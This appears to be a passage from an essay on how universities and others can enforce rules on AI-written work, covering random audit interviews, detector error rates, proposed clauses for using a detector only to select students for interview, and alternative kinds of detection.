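| 26% | 20.3 | about 99 | 35 hours |
| 100% | 78 | about 26 | 133 hours |

A 5% audit wouldn't deter this student unless the penalty were about five times as large. It would deter someone who stood to gain less than 3.9, and it might also deter her if a failed interview led the university to re-examine all her earlier work.

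How well this rule works depends mainly on how accurate the interview is. If the penalty is just large enough to deter cheating, an honest student in this example has an expected loss of about 0.5. That would rise to about 14 if the interview wrongly failed a third of honest students, which is roughly the share of beginners who struggled to explain their own programs. A university can avoid treating those students as cheats by grading them on what they understand, but it would then have to interview everyone, since it would be unfair to mark down only the 5% who were selected.

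An audit also lets a university estimate what share of all the essays were AI-written, which it can't do from detector flags. If it interviewed 500 students drawn from 10,000 and 127 failed, it could estimate that share at about 30%, give or take five percentage points. It could then run its detector on the same 500 essays to estimate how many AI-written ones the detector misses.

Ordinary software should draw the names. When Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their AI examiner to choose one of eight case studies at random, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. Their staff check the marking of exams on which the models disagree in certain ways, about 3% of the total in the second term, but not a random sample, so they could miss an exam that all three models misjudged.

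Random audits don't work well for rare violations. If ten in every million requests to an AI company came from people seeking help with weapons, staff who read 50,000 random requests would probably find none or one.

### Clauses for a rule that keeps a detector

Some people still want detectors to play a supporting role. According to Ansari, Curtis argues that universities need a middle option between banning AI and allowing any use of it, and that they can enforce the limits with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. Ansari replies that such limits only make cheating less convenient unless a direct check backs them up. Ansari also examined 55 policy documents, mostly from universities and nearly half from Britain, and found that 23 took a position on detection. Sixteen of those rejected detectors, five allowed them only as an indicator, and one required them.

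A university could satisfy both views by using a detector only to choose whom to interview. Its rule might read like this:

1. Staff may use the detector only while its false positive rate is below 0.5% and it catches at least 80% of text from current models.
2. An independent tester checks both rates every term, and again within a month of any major model release. The false positive test uses at least 600 recent essays that students wrote under supervision.
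3. Nobody may accuse a student of misconduct without a second kind of evidence, such as an interview or a record of her AI use.
4. If the detector fails a test, or nobody carries one out, staff must stop using it and choose students for interview at random.

With 600 essays, the tester could be reasonably sure that the false accusation rate was below 0.5% only if the detector made no false accusations. Without the minimum detection rate, a detector that flagged nothing would pass.

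Parts of this rule already exist. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale tested a detector on manuscripts that the American Association for Cancer Research received before ChatGPT was released. It flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%).

Wikipedia's deletion page, quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, warns that signs of AI style "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for a judgement. Washington State University also required evidence beyond a detector's flag, but instructors still took students to hearings on a flag alone. A university can prevent this by requiring the second piece of evidence before anyone makes an accusation.

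An automatic fallback needs a measurable standard to trigger it. Neither the EU's Article 50 nor China's labelling measures contain one. Of Ansari's 55 documents, 32 are interim guidance, drafts or pages under review. That status makes them easier to change, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop using a detector that has begun to fail.

### What somebody still has to detect

A few of these rules remove the need to tell AI work from human work. A court can punish a lawyer for an invented citation without knowing whether AI wrote the brief, and a teacher who lets students use AI freely doesn't need to know who wrote an essay. Laws against sharing intimate images can work the same way if they cover both real and fake ones.

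Other rules replace the AI detector with another kind of detection. Exam staff look for earpieces, AI companies look for false passports, and software that records writing has to distinguish composing from copying. This can be an improvement, because an invigilator who finds an earpiece can show it to a misconduct panel, and the student can respond. It is less of an improvement when the student takes the exam in her bedroom, where the university sees only what her camera shows.
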